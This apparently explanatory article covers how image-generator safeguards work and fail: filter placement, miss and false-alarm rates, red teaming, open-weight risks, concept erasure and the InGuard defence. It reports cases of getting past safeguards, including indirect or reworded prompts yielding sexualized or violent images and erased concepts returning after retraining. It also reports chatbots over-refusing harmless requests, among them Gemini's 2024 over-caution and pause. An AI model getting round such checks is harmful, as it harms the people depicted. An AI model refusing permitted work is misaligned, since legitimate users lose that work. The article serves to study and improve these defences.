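# Why image-generation safeguards fail and how safety testing before release should work

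## How does an image generator work, and where do its safeguards sit?

An image generator is an AI system that makes or alters pictures from written instructions, uploaded pictures or both. The best-known ones run inside chat services such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Others are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. OpenAI alone counts more than 3 billion images a week across its products, according to the news report *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026).

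Some of the pictures people ask for would hurt someone. A non-consensual intimate image is a sexual or nude picture of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, includes AI-made pictures where the law covers them. Graphic violence means realistic gore, which can distress people who see it. Deceptive pictures show real people or events falsely, and people use them for fraud, harassment and political disinformation. Companies therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a generator from producing or delivering harmful images. Each safeguard acts at a particular point in the making of a picture.

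### From noise to picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, and their training starts with spoiling pictures. A program takes a clean image and mixes in random noise, a little more at each step, until only static remains. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, set out the standard formula, which in words is:

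noisy picture = √a × clean picture + √(1 − a) × random noise

The number a ranges from almost 1 (a nearly clean picture) to almost 0 (nearly pure noise). A neural network receives the noisy picture and estimates the noise in it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, also called weights, to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the noise that was added.

Generation works in reverse, starting from pure static. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as coarse-to-fine refinement, in which rough structure appears before detail. To reduce computation, most current systems work on a compressed version of the image and expand it into a full picture at the end.

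The user's text steers every step. A component called a text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers, and the network draws on these as it estimates the noise. Many systems then strengthen the effect by making two estimates, one with the text and one without, and exaggerating the gap between them:

estimate used = estimate without text + g × (estimate with text − estimate without text)

When g is 0, the words have no effect. When g is 1, the program uses the plain text-based estimate, and higher values push the picture more strongly toward the request. The calculation doesn't distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, so it moves the picture toward whatever the text describes, as far as the network has learned to draw it.

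### When a language model takes part

In 2023 OpenAI put a chat model in front of a separate diffusion model. ChatGPT wrote the prompt for the picture and could decline to write one, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains. Newer multimodal systems bring the two parts closer together. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts them into three designs:

- An autoregressive model cuts images into tokens, small coded pieces comparable to the word fragments of a text, and one network predicts them one after another, just as it would continue a sentence.
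- A deep hybrid handles text and picture in one network but draws the picture by diffusion.
- A shallow hybrid, such as the open-weight Qwen-Image, has a language model that can also interpret images process the request and pass its internal representation to a separate diffusion model.

OpenAI moved from diffusion to the autoregressive design in March 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator that is built into the chat model and can use everything the model has learned.

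Better comprehension helps people who want a harmful picture as well as those who want a complicated diagram. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave two diffusion models and five multimodal models prompts chosen to elicit unsafe images, with all external safeguards switched off. On the longest and most descriptive prompts, the diffusion models produced unsafe images 28% and 20% of the time, while the multimodal models did so between 30% and 61% of the time.

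Much of that gap arose because the diffusion models could not follow the prompts. On a sample of 50 complicated prompts, one diffusion model returned garbled pictures 80% of the time, and still did so 75.5% of the time when the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones. No multimodal model returned garbled pictures more than 5.5% of the time. When the researchers translated the descriptive prompts into Chinese, the diffusion models' unsafe score fell to zero because they could not understand the language. The difference seems to come from how well a model understands text rather than how it draws, since Bagel, one of the five multimodal models, also draws by diffusion. A developer who improves a model's understanding of language should therefore expect to lose some of the protection that came from its failure to understand unsafe prompts.

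### Text alone, or somebody's photograph

Generating a picture from text and editing an uploaded photograph carry different risks, even though they feel like one product to the user. From text alone, a generator can reproduce a particular face only if it learned that face in training, and in practice those faces mostly belong to famous people. OpenAI found that its 2025 model could depict many public figures from text. It allowed users to depict adult public figures within its content rules and let public figures opt out.

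An image generator can depict someone who was not in its training data, such as a classmate, a colleague or a child, if a user uploads a photograph of them. The photograph supplies the face, the body and often the setting. Improvements in editing increase the risk of abuse, because good editing keeps the person recognizable while changing everything else. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, on a model released in September 2026, OpenAI warns that the added realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, including sexual ones of real people.

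At the 2025 launch, OpenAI dealt with the most dangerous case by refusing all edits to realistic photographs of children, which requires a classifier that can recognize a child. On a test set of almost 4,000 images, OpenAI's classifier found 97% of the realistic pictures of children, and about one in five of its "child" labels was wrong. OpenAI had deliberately tuned it that way, preferring to refuse some pictures of young-looking adults.

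A LoRA is a small add-on file that teaches an existing model a new subject, such as a real person, from a handful of pictures. Qiu and colleagues cite a survey of CivitAI, a site for sharing models and add-ons, in which 33,804 of 221,304 items (15.27%) were flagged as targeting real individuals.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a former classmate and asks for an edit that would turn it into a non-consensual intimate image.

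Developers apply the first safeguard when they select the training data. OpenAI uses classifiers to keep explicit material out of its training sets. Google removed unsafe and violent images from the data for its Imagen 4 model and also filtered the captions, according to its *Imagen 4 Model Card*. The reasoning is that a network is bad at drawing things that rarely appear in its training data.

A prompt filter checks each request before the system makes an image. When a request includes a photograph, the words alone may reveal little, so for Images 2.5 OpenAI analyzes the upload and the text together to spot malicious edits. Uploads also go through hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each file with a library of fingerprints of known CSAM. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes a separate classifier that looks for abuse material no library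 yet contains.

A language model can refuse the request or rewrite it into something acceptable. Where this happens depends on the product. In the 2025 version of ChatGPT, the chat model could refuse first, and the prompt filter ran only after the chat model had called the image tool. Rewriting can prevent many violations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares two modes of one product on requests written to provoke violations. Before any filtering, the ordinary mode produced a rule-breaking picture in 22.0% of attempts. The "thinking" mode, whose model OpenAI had trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones, did so in 6.7%.

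If the request gets through those steps, the image model starts to draw, and any changes the developer made to the model itself take effect. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) reports that one of the company's image models was trained further on chosen examples and on feedback from people and automated critics. Concept removal goes further by changing a trained model so that it can no longer draw a chosen kind of content.

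A safeguard can also interrupt the drawing. A few steps in, a diffusion model's estimate of the finished picture shows a recognizable scene. *InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, uses a detector that inspects this estimate and can halt the process. Across five open-weight models, this avoided at least half of the drawing steps on the requests it stopped.

The output filter checks the finished image before the user sees it. Its advantage over the earlier safeguards is that it judges the image itself instead of predicting what it will show. OpenAI's version in 2025 combined CSAM classifiers with a model trained to reason about the company's content rules.

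Any image that passes the output filter reaches the user, and the remaining measures deal with the consequences. When an upload matched known CSAM, OpenAI rejected it, banned the account and reported the case to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports. OpenAI also marks pictures from Images 2.5 with both C2PA metadata, a record of origin stored in the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These machine-readable marks help other services recognize an AI-made picture. They help the classmate much less, since a sexual image of her humiliates her even if software can tell that it is synthetic.

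### What remains when the weights are public

A company controls this whole chain when it runs its generator as an online service, but when it publishes the weights, it hands over the model and keeps the other parts.

| Safeguard | When it acts | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | Before training | Remains |
| Prompt filter and upload checks | Before drawing | Present only if whoever runs the copy installs them |
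| Refusal or rewriting by a language model | Before drawing | Remains only if that language model is part of the download |
| Changes to the image model | Before release; they take effect during drawing | Remain until someone retrains the copy |
| Check on the half-finished image | During drawing | Present only if whoever runs the copy installs it |
| Output filter | After drawing | Present only if whoever runs the copy keeps it on |
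| Account limits and reporting | After delivery, or at upload | Gone, since there is no account |
| Machine-readable marks | At delivery | Usually up to whoever runs the copy |

The safeguards that remain may be weak. The Alibaba team wrote descriptions of real pornographic images and used them, without any tricks, as prompts for five current open-weight models. An automatic labeler judged between 30.5% and 76.9% of the resulting pictures pornographic, depending on the model. Add-on files can then restore or sharpen what a developer left out, and Qiu and colleagues point out that the sites hosting these files still rely heavily on uploaders' own descriptions to decide what is acceptable.

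### Miss rate, false alarm rate and red teaming

The miss rate is the share of harmful requests or images that a safeguard lets through. In its test of Images 2.0 in ordinary mode, OpenAI made 3,112 pictures from hostile prompts, and an automatic grader judged that 685 broke the rules. The image check caught 598 of those and the prompt check caught 529. Both missed 27, a combined miss rate of 3.9%. If the checks had failed independently, both would have missed about 20, so they had some weaknesses in common.

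Those 27 pictures are 3.9% of the harmful images but only 0.9% of all the images in the test. In thinking mode the filters did worse, missing 58 of 464 harmful images, or 12.5%. Yet the share of all attempts that ended in an undetected harmful picture was slightly lower, at 0.8%, because the model had generated fewer harmful pictures. OpenAI cautions that such figures come from prompts designed to cause trouble and do not describe ordinary traffic. But at 3 billion images a week, one undetected harmful picture per million would mean 3,000 a week.

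The false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests or images that a safeguard blocks. It usually rises as the miss rate falls. When OpenAI added chat-model refusals to the filters around its 2025 generator, unsafe results on one test set fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, while wrongful refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. The requests in that set came from people testing the generator's limits, so many of the harmless ones probably came close to breaking its rules. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, the same change raised wrongful refusals only from 0.4% to 0.7% and reduced unsafe results only from 7.1% to 6.8%. Both rates are therefore hard to interpret without a description of the requests tested.

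Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail. For the 2025 generator, OpenAI had vetted outsiders try to get around the safeguards, then turned thousands of their conversations into a repeatable automated test. It also had programs write thousands more conversations. The first of the two test sets above came from that exercise. Red teaming is good at finding failures, but because red teamers look for weak spots, it gives a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter one.

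## Why do harmful images get past the filters?

Some harmful images are easy to generate. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualized pictures of women and children in response to simple requests, according to the University of Oxford. Failures are more puzzling when a company filters both prompts and output images, tests those filters, and still delivers pictures that its own rules forbid. These failures have several causes, and more accurate filters would remove only some of them.

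### The filter and the generator understand the request differently

A prompt filter is usually a separate program with its own language model. It has to check every request quickly, so developers tend to choose a small model. *InGuard* gives the example of BERT, a compact text encoder from 2018, and argues that the small size limits how accurately such a filter can judge risk. The image generator has its own text encoder, which is often much larger. The two encoders turn the same sentence into different lists of numbers, and the filter's decision is based on a list that the generator never uses. If the generator's encoder captures a harmful meaning that the filter's encoder misses, the request passes and the generator produces the image.

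InGuard, from Alibaba, attaches its risk classifier to the generator's own text encoder. It also steers risky requests toward safe pictures and checks the half-finished image. In Alibaba's own test, the three measures together reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8%, as good as or better than a conventional pair of filters. The test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sharing the text encoder, because the figure covers all three measures.

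Output filters are similarly limited to the kinds of content they were trained to recognize. The checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight diffusion models, flags sexual content. NudeNet, a popular open-source detector, detects nudity and particular body parts. Neither can be relied on to catch gore, and a detector trained on photographs may need further training before it works well on generated images.

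Leng and colleagues measured how often three automatic checkers agree with people. Two annotators labeled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's checker matched their verdict on 59.0% of the images, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial service for screening content, on 89.2%. These figures don't separate harmful images the checkers missed from safe images they flagged. Even the best checker disagreed with the annotators on about one image in nine, but the annotators sometimes disagreed with each other too, so some of these disagreements are probably over images that reasonable people would judge differently.

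### Harmless parts, harmful whole

A filter that scores words or objects one at a time will miss harm that comes from their combination. A named mayor, a hotel lobby and an envelope of banknotes are each harmless, but together they can make a false picture of a bribe. The same problem arises when users upload images to edit. A holiday photograph contains nothing to block, and an instruction to change someone's clothes is normal in a fashion app. Whether the edit is harmful depends on what the instruction would do to that photograph, so OpenAI began to analyze uploads and text together.

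Even a joint check has to predict a picture that doesn't exist yet, and the generator will add many details that the user never mentioned. Leng and colleagues gave several multimodal models ten requests for sexual images, all worded in gender-neutral terms. Bagel drew women 80% of the time, while Janus Pro drew men 82% of the time. A prompt filter could not have predicted either result from the wording. The same request can produce many different pictures, some much worse than others, and the filter has to give a single answer for all of them.

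According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* (2026), the BBC reported in June 2026 that the British security company Mindgard had obtained violent and sexualized images from ChatGPT with an instruction that specified neither. OpenAI replied that it had added safeguards against that type of prompt.

### Consent and age

Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of herself and asks to see how she would look in a bikini. Her former partner then uploads the same photograph with the same words, but without her consent. A filter that checks only the words and the photograph must either block both requests or allow both. More training data or a larger model can't change this, because the input doesn't show whether she consented.

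A company can respond by refusing the whole category of edits, which also turns away people who want pictures of themselves. Or it can seek more information, for example by checking that the person in the photograph is the account holder. But that check requires users to hand over biometric data, and it wouldn't help with a group photograph.

Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told reporters covering the Mindgard findings, "Models do not understand intent. They do not understand context." The first claim is probably too strong for current systems, since users often reveal their intent in how they phrase a request, and a good language model can pick that up. But the wording rarely shows whether the user has consent, and a user without it can claim to have it.

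A classifier can estimate age from a face, but a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may look the same age, and the rules depend on actual age. A developer can only choose which way to err, and OpenAI chose to refuse some young-looking adults. Whether an image is deceptive also depends on facts outside the picture. An invented scene of a flooded city is an illustration in a novel but disinformation under a false news headline, and someone usually adds the headline after generating the image.

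### More capable models understand more indirect requests

The comparison by Leng and colleagues also tested whether an added filter can replace the accidental protection that weaker generators gave.

The researchers assembled 1,184 prompts covering sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. They took 500 from toxic posts on the message board 4chan, 404 from Lexica, a site where people share generated pictures and their prompts, and 220 from I2P, a research collection. Another 30 came from a fixed template filled in with unsafe phrases, and the last 30 were longer, more descriptive versions of those. Seven models each generated ten pictures per prompt, 82,880 in all. The unsafe score is the share of those pictures that the Moderation API labeled unsafe, averaged over the prompts in a set.

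In a second test, the researchers ran the pictures through a separate unsafe-image detector, discarded those it flagged, and graded the rest as before. The table gives the unsafe scores for the remaining pictures.

| Model | Type | I2P | Lexica | 4chan | Template | Long template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | Diffusion | 2.9% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | Diffusion | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 20.3% | 15.0% |
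| Bagel | Multimodal | 7.3% | 10.0% | 14.4% | 26.7% | 32.7% |
| Janus | Multimodal | 16.5% | 15.0% | 14.7% | 54.3% | 37.3% |
| Janus Pro | Multimodal | 12.1% | 12.2% | 10.0% | 52.3% | 44.3% |
| TokenFlow | Multimodal | 5.1% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 31.0% | 30.0% |
| VILA-U | Multimodal | 17.3% | 19.1% | 36.9% | 55.3% | 46.0% |

The filter missed most of the unsafe pictures. On the long prompts, it lowered Janus Pro's score from 61.3% to 44.3%, so it let through about 72% of the pictures that the Moderation API flagged as unsafe. TokenFlow's score was 30.0% both with and without the filter. For the two diffusion models, the filter let through about 68% and 75% of the unsafe pictures. Apart from TokenFlow's, then, the multimodal models' pictures don't seem to have been much harder to catch than the diffusion models'. The filter missed more of them because the multimodal models produced more unsafe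 pictures.

The models' ranking is less certain than the general pattern. When the researchers graded the unfiltered pictures with Unsafe Diffusion instead of the Moderation API, Janus scored 31.3% on the long prompts, below both diffusion models (38.3% and 33.7%). All seven models are open-weight, and one off-the-shelf detector is a poor substitute for a large company's defenses. The researchers also tested DALL·E 2, an older OpenAI model that they could reach only through the company's own filters, and it scored 1.0% on the long prompts. FLUX.1-schnell, an open-weight diffusion model, scored 35.0% with the same grader. Leng and colleagues attribute DALL·E 2's low scores largely to the built-in filters, though its age and weaker language ability may have contributed.

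How well an image generator understands a prompt affects what a filter has to catch. In one example, researchers gave four models a crude slang complaint about a run-down place. The two diffusion models drew the swear words as lettering, while Janus and VILA-U drew squalid, decaying surroundings. A filter based on a list of bad words would block this prompt, even though the resulting picture is fairly harmless. The same filter would allow a polite description of something dreadful, which a capable generator would understand.

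A generator's language skills widen the gap further. On the Chinese versions of the long prompts, which the diffusion models could not handle, Janus still scored 18.3% and VILA-U 24.3%. These scores are lower than in English, but an English-only filter would stop none of these requests at the prompt stage. An unchanged filter can therefore become less effective when a developer upgrades the generator, and test results from the previous version no longer apply. In October 2026, *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026) reported that researchers had got past OpenAI's and Google's blocks on nude images and that newer models were apparently even more susceptible.

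Developers can also use the better language model in their safeguards, as OpenAI did in its "thinking" mode. The danger comes from a difference in ability between the generator and its safeguards, which a company can keep small by upgrading both together.

### What two filters achieve together

Companies often describe their safeguards as layers, on the theory that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on whether the layers miss the same things. The combined miss rate of two filters is:

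combined miss rate = miss rate of the first × share of those misses that the second also misses

Suppose a prompt filter misses 10% of harmful requests and an output filter misses 5% of the resulting pictures. If their errors are independent, the output filter also misses 5% of the pictures made from requests that got past the prompt filter, so the combined miss rate is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 50 would produce a picture that reaches the user.

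Now suppose that half of what passes the prompt filter also passes the output filter. The combined rate is 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%, or 500 delivered pictures, which is ten times as many with the same two filters and the same individual test scores. This is the worst possible result, because two filters together can't miss more than the better one misses alone. The prompt filter might save some computing time, but it stops none of the harmful pictures that the output filter lets through.

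Real filters fall somewhere between these extremes. OpenAI's two checks on Images 2.0 were fairly close to independent in ordinary mode, but they could overlap more on a kind of request that the company's test prompts didn't include.

Filters that share training examples, a base model or a set of rules tend to have the same blind spots. If a company's rules don't mention a certain harm, every filter that follows them will let it through. Filters that use different information, such as the words of the request and the finished picture, are more likely to miss different requests. To measure how often harmful requests get past two filters, a developer has to run both on the same set of requests and count the ones that pass both. Multiplying the filters' separate miss rates assumes that they fail independently, which still has to be tested.

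### What happens when people try again

Miss rates usually describe one attempt, and a person who wants a harmful picture can make many. If each attempt has the same chance m of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a safeguard misses 5% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts in an evening has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one harmful image past it.

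| Miss rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which may not be true. An average miss rate of 5% could mean that every harmful request has a 5% chance of getting through on each attempt, perhaps because the generator starts from fresh random noise and draws a different picture. It could also mean that the filter always blocks 95% of different harmful requests and always passes the other 5%. In the second case, repeating a blocked request achieves nothing, but anyone who finds a request that works can reuse it and share it. The formula would then overstate how often repetition succeeds and understate the damage from finding one request that works.

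People also learn from refusals. Someone who changes the request after each one may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, so the figures in the table aren't an upper limit. According to IBTimes UK, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that known techniques could override the safeguards of every AI system it had tested. That finding concerned AI systems in general, but it is consistent with the conclusion that a small miss rate gives limited protection against people with time and skill.

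A company can lower m by improving its filters or lower n by limiting attempts. With the same filters, an account limit that stops a user after five refused attempts lowers the 64% in the table to 23%. The limit works only as long as opening a new account is harder than making another attempt.

### The price of a stricter filter

The simplest way to lower a miss rate is to block more. But most requests are harmless, so even a small false alarm rate produces many wrongful refusals.

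A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are harmful. Its filter misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It therefore lets through 500 harmful requests and blocks 9,500, but it also blocks 99,900 of the 9,990,000 harmless requests. Only about 9% of the blocked requests are harmful.

The same filter would look excellent in a test where half the prompts are harmful. With 10,000 prompts of each kind, it would stop 9,500 harmful ones and only 100 harmless ones, so 99% of its refusals would be correct. This improvement comes entirely from the different mix of requests. With the first set of numbers, a company that automatically banned every user whose request was refused would mostly ban people who had done nothing wrong.

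Suppose the company tightens the filter, lowering the miss rate to 1% but raising the false alarm rate to 5%. The filter then lets through 100 harmful requests instead of 500, but wrongly blocks 499,500 harmless ones instead of 99,900. It wrongly blocks 999 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Almost anyone would accept that tradeoff for CSAM, but few would for mild cartoon violence, so it makes little sense to apply the same level of strictness to every kind of content.

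### Why harmless requests look harmful

Some users get more false alarms than others. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) traces the reason to the text encoder, which places phrases with similar meanings close together in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Some safeguards rely on unsafe phrases sharing a few directions in this space, which would let a program recognize or remove them all at once. The researchers tested whether unsafe phrases do share directions, using 30 unsafe terms in each of seven categories, including violence, self-harm and hate.

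The seven harmful categories had little in common. They overlapped about as much as unrelated harmless subjects do, and much less than groups of dog breeds, which the researchers used as an example of related subjects. Directions calculated from six categories covered the seventh poorly. By the researchers' measure, a single category took up about 22 directions and all seven together took up about 187. A safeguard meant to cover all seven therefore has to cover a large part of the space, including places where harmless phrases lie.

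To see which harmless phrases get wrongly flagged, the team trained a simple classifier that caught 94.5% of unsafe terms it hadn't seen before. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms, but 27.0% of harmless terms from neighboring subjects, such as medical emergencies, combat sports and historical wars. These percentages don't carry over to commercial filters, because the classifier was a laboratory tool that judged short terms. But if a commercial filter behaved the same way, it would wrongly refuse someone illustrating a first-aid leaflet about eight times as often as someone drawing landscapes. An overall false alarm rate would hide this difference, because requests for landscapes are much more common.

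In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to draw people after users posted historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two explanations in a company blog post. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and the model had become much more cautious than the company intended, refusing some harmless requests. The pause was itself a broader form of over-blocking, since Gemini refused every request for a picture of a person until Google began to restore the feature in August 2024 with a newer image model.

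Developers can find such problems before release only if their test sets include harmless requests that are close to harmful ones. Many published collections contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that refused everything would get a perfect score. Others include harmless prompts that are too easy, such as plain captions from the web. The Alibaba team tried to fill this gap with the RevGen Safety Benchmark, which has 10,000 prompts covering pornography, gore and protected cartoon characters, including harmless prompts written close to the boundary of each category.

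The benchmark's cartoon characters are an inoffensive example of how it works. Its rules forbid SpongeBob SquarePants but allow his neighbor, Patrick Star. They forbid the robot cat Doraemon but allow a round blue robot animal that resembles him. A filter that blocks anything like SpongeBob will score well on the forbidden characters and badly on the similar ones that are allowed. To confirm that the harmless prompts were harmless, the team generated images from them with five models. An automatic labeler flagged no more than 3.2% of the images in any harmless group.

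On this benchmark, InGuard disturbed 57.5% to 73.5% fewer harmless requests than a conventional pair of filters and was at least as safe. Part of its method is to block the worst requests, alter the doubtful ones so that they lead to a safe picture, and leave the rest alone. So a safeguard with better information can reduce both misses and false alarms. However, the same team designed the benchmark and the safeguard, and prepared the training and test prompts by the same procedure, so InGuard probably had an advantage that it would lose on other people's requests.

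### When the line itself is in the wrong place

A filter that enforces its rule perfectly can still allow harm if the rule covers the wrong thing. On October 1, 2026, the *Guardian* published a test in which its reporters asked chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. The newspaper ran the test after Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. It isn't known which software was used to alter the photograph.

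ChatGPT and Grok removed a hijab from an image when asked, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026). Both refused to remove a dress, although Grok offered to replace it with underwear. Gemini refused at first but complied with a reworded request. Anthropic's Claude, which has no image generator, replied that it would not make such an edit even if it could. All four companies declined to comment to the Guardian, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026).

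When the reporters asked about the difference, ChatGPT answered that removing a dress exposes the body, whereas removing a hijab changes a head covering. But it acknowledged that exposing the hair of a woman who wears a headscarf can be a serious violation of her privacy or religious practice. A chatbot's account of its own behavior isn't reliable evidence of how its safeguards work, but the pattern of refusals also suggests that they are based on nudity. Safeguards based on nudity don't protect a woman who covers her hair in front of strangers from images that expose it.

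Gemini's first refusal cited the need for consent from real people, but the woman in the picture did not exist. The system apparently could not tell, or did not check, whether she was real. The test was small and used generated portraits, so it can't show how often these products would make the same edit to a photograph of a real woman.

These failures don't appear in a company's miss rate. If the rules forbid only nudity and sexual content, a tester who grades the hijab edit against them will record a harmless request that the filter correctly allowed. Someone has to question the rules themselves, preferably people from the groups that the rules don't protect. A better rule would also be hard to apply. A ban on removing religious clothing would stop a woman from editing her own photo to see herself with a new hairstyle, and a rule that depends on her consent would be hard to enforce because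 the filter can't tell whether she gave it.

Image tools sometimes make harmful changes that nobody asked for. A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, uploaded photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot tools, and reported that 22 of them replaced the hijab with invented hair. The account appeared in Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026) and is not backed by a published study, so the count is only a rough indication. Prompt and output filters would not catch this change, because the request is for a professional portrait and the result is an ordinary picture of a woman with her hair showing. A safeguard would have to compare the finished picture with the uploaded photograph to detect the harm.

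## Can the harmful ability be taken out of the model itself?

A generator that couldn't produce sexual images of real people wouldn't need a filter to catch them. Developers try to limit what a model can produce by choosing its training data, retraining it to remove a concept, and intervening while it generates an image. Each method reduces the number of harmful images, but none reliably removes the ability, and all of them protect less once the weights are public.

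### Choosing the training pictures

A large training set holds billions of captioned pictures, too many for people to review, so developers use programs to filter them. A classifier scores each picture for sexual or violent content, and the developer discards those that score above a cutoff. Hash matching removes known CSAM, and a word search can remove pictures with unwanted captions.

Even a good classifier misses many explicit pictures at this scale. If 2 million of 2 billion pictures are explicit and the classifier misses 2% of those, 40,000 stay in. A stricter cutoff catches more but also discards harmless pictures, especially pictures of people. In late 2022, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, filtered the data for version 2.0 so strictly that few pictures of people remained, and users had trouble generating good ones. The company loosened the filter for version 2.1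 a few weeks later.

OpenAI had a related problem with DALL·E 2 the same year. Its filters made the word "woman" 14% rarer in the captions but "man" only 6% rarer, probably because sexual pictures on the web more often show women. OpenAI had to give some of the remaining pictures extra weight to correct the imbalance.

### Why a model can draw what it never saw

Image generators are useful because they can combine concepts they learned separately. A model can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one, because it learned astronauts, horses and riding from different pictures. The same ability can produce harmful content. A model that learned adult nudity from lawful pictures and children's appearance from family photographs may be able to combine the two, even if its training set contained no CSAM.

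To prevent this through data selection alone, a developer has to remove either pictures of children or nudity from the training data. A model trained without pictures of children is bad at illustrating birthday cards and schoolbooks. Losing some skill at anatomy and classical art by removing nudity is probably easier to accept.

Photo editing makes the choice starker. Because the upload supplies the person, only the sexual content is left for the developer to remove.

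### What Stanford found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public list of more than 5 billion links to captioned pictures on the web, compiled by the German nonprofit LAION. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which reported 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in the list. Outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them.

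Thiel compared the fingerprints of pictures that LAION's own classifier had scored as probably unsafe with those of known abuse images. To find abuse images that no fingerprint library contained, Thiel also searched for pictures similar to the matches and used machine-learning classifiers. Outside organizations verified many of these new candidates. The count is probably too low, because some pictures had already disappeared from the web and LAION's classifier missed some unsafe ones, but it comes to less than one entry per million.

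The finding showed that a collection gathered automatically from the web can contain illegal pictures even when its makers run a safety classifier, but not that those pictures gave Stable Diffusion its ability to produce CSAM. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but noted that the model could also combine the separate concepts of children and sexual activity. A dataset without the illegal pictures would have spared the victims the repeated use of their images, but might not have removed the ability.

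LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. This did not change the models already trained on the old version. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards.

### Training a concept away

Retraining from scratch on cleaner data is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to change a finished model. One of the first was Erased Stable Diffusion, which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues described in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). It reverses the calculation that normally pushes a picture toward the user's words. The method keeps an untouched copy of the model as a teacher and trains a second copy to produce this noise estimate whenever the prompt names the unwanted concept:

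target = estimate without text − η × (estimate with concept − estimate without text)

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose at one point in the picture the teacher estimates 0.40 without text and 0.50 with the concept. With η at 1, the second copy learns to estimate 0.30, which is as far below 0.40 as 0.50 is above it. After enough training, naming the concept steers the picture away from it. The method needs no example pictures because the model generates its own.

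Limiting the training to the layers that take in the text prompt mostly affects prompts that name the concept outright. For nudity, the researchers changed the other layers instead, because a prompt can produce a nude picture without mentioning nudity. The method reduced sexual content about as well as training on censored data did, at a small fraction of the cost.

The objective changes how the model responds to a request but doesn't find and delete what the model has learned about the concept. Later evaluations found problems consistent with this. Amara and colleagues, in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), tested removal methods on more than 100 concepts and found that the methods also affected similar and related subjects, which came out distorted or in lower quality. *InGuard* cites this side effect as a reason not to alter the model's parameters.

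Removed content can also return by accident. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar and colleagues took models from which a concept had apparently been removed and trained them further on harmless, seemingly unrelated pictures. Some of the models began to generate the concept again. This can happen even if a company never publishes its weights, because companies routinely train their models further to improve them. A test done right after the removal is therefore weak evidence about the version customers use six months later.

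### InGuard's three stages

A safeguard can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and act on what passes through the model as it generates an image. InGuard, the Alibaba system that shares the generator's text encoder, does this in three stages.

The first stage averages the encoder's lists of numbers into one list for the whole prompt. A small network grades that list for pornography, gore and protected cartoon characters. Depending on the grade, InGuard blocks the prompt, sends it to the second stage or lets it pass unchanged. A cartoon character alone doesn't make InGuard block a prompt, but the third stage can still stop the picture.

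The second stage looks for the words responsible. It has a list of 34 unsafe concepts in English and Chinese, and uses only those that fit the grade. It replaces each word of the prompt in turn, encodes the sentence again and measures how much of the meaning now lies outside the unsafe concepts. If replacing a word makes an unusually large difference, that word probably carried the problem. The program then mixes the word's original numbers with a cleaned version:

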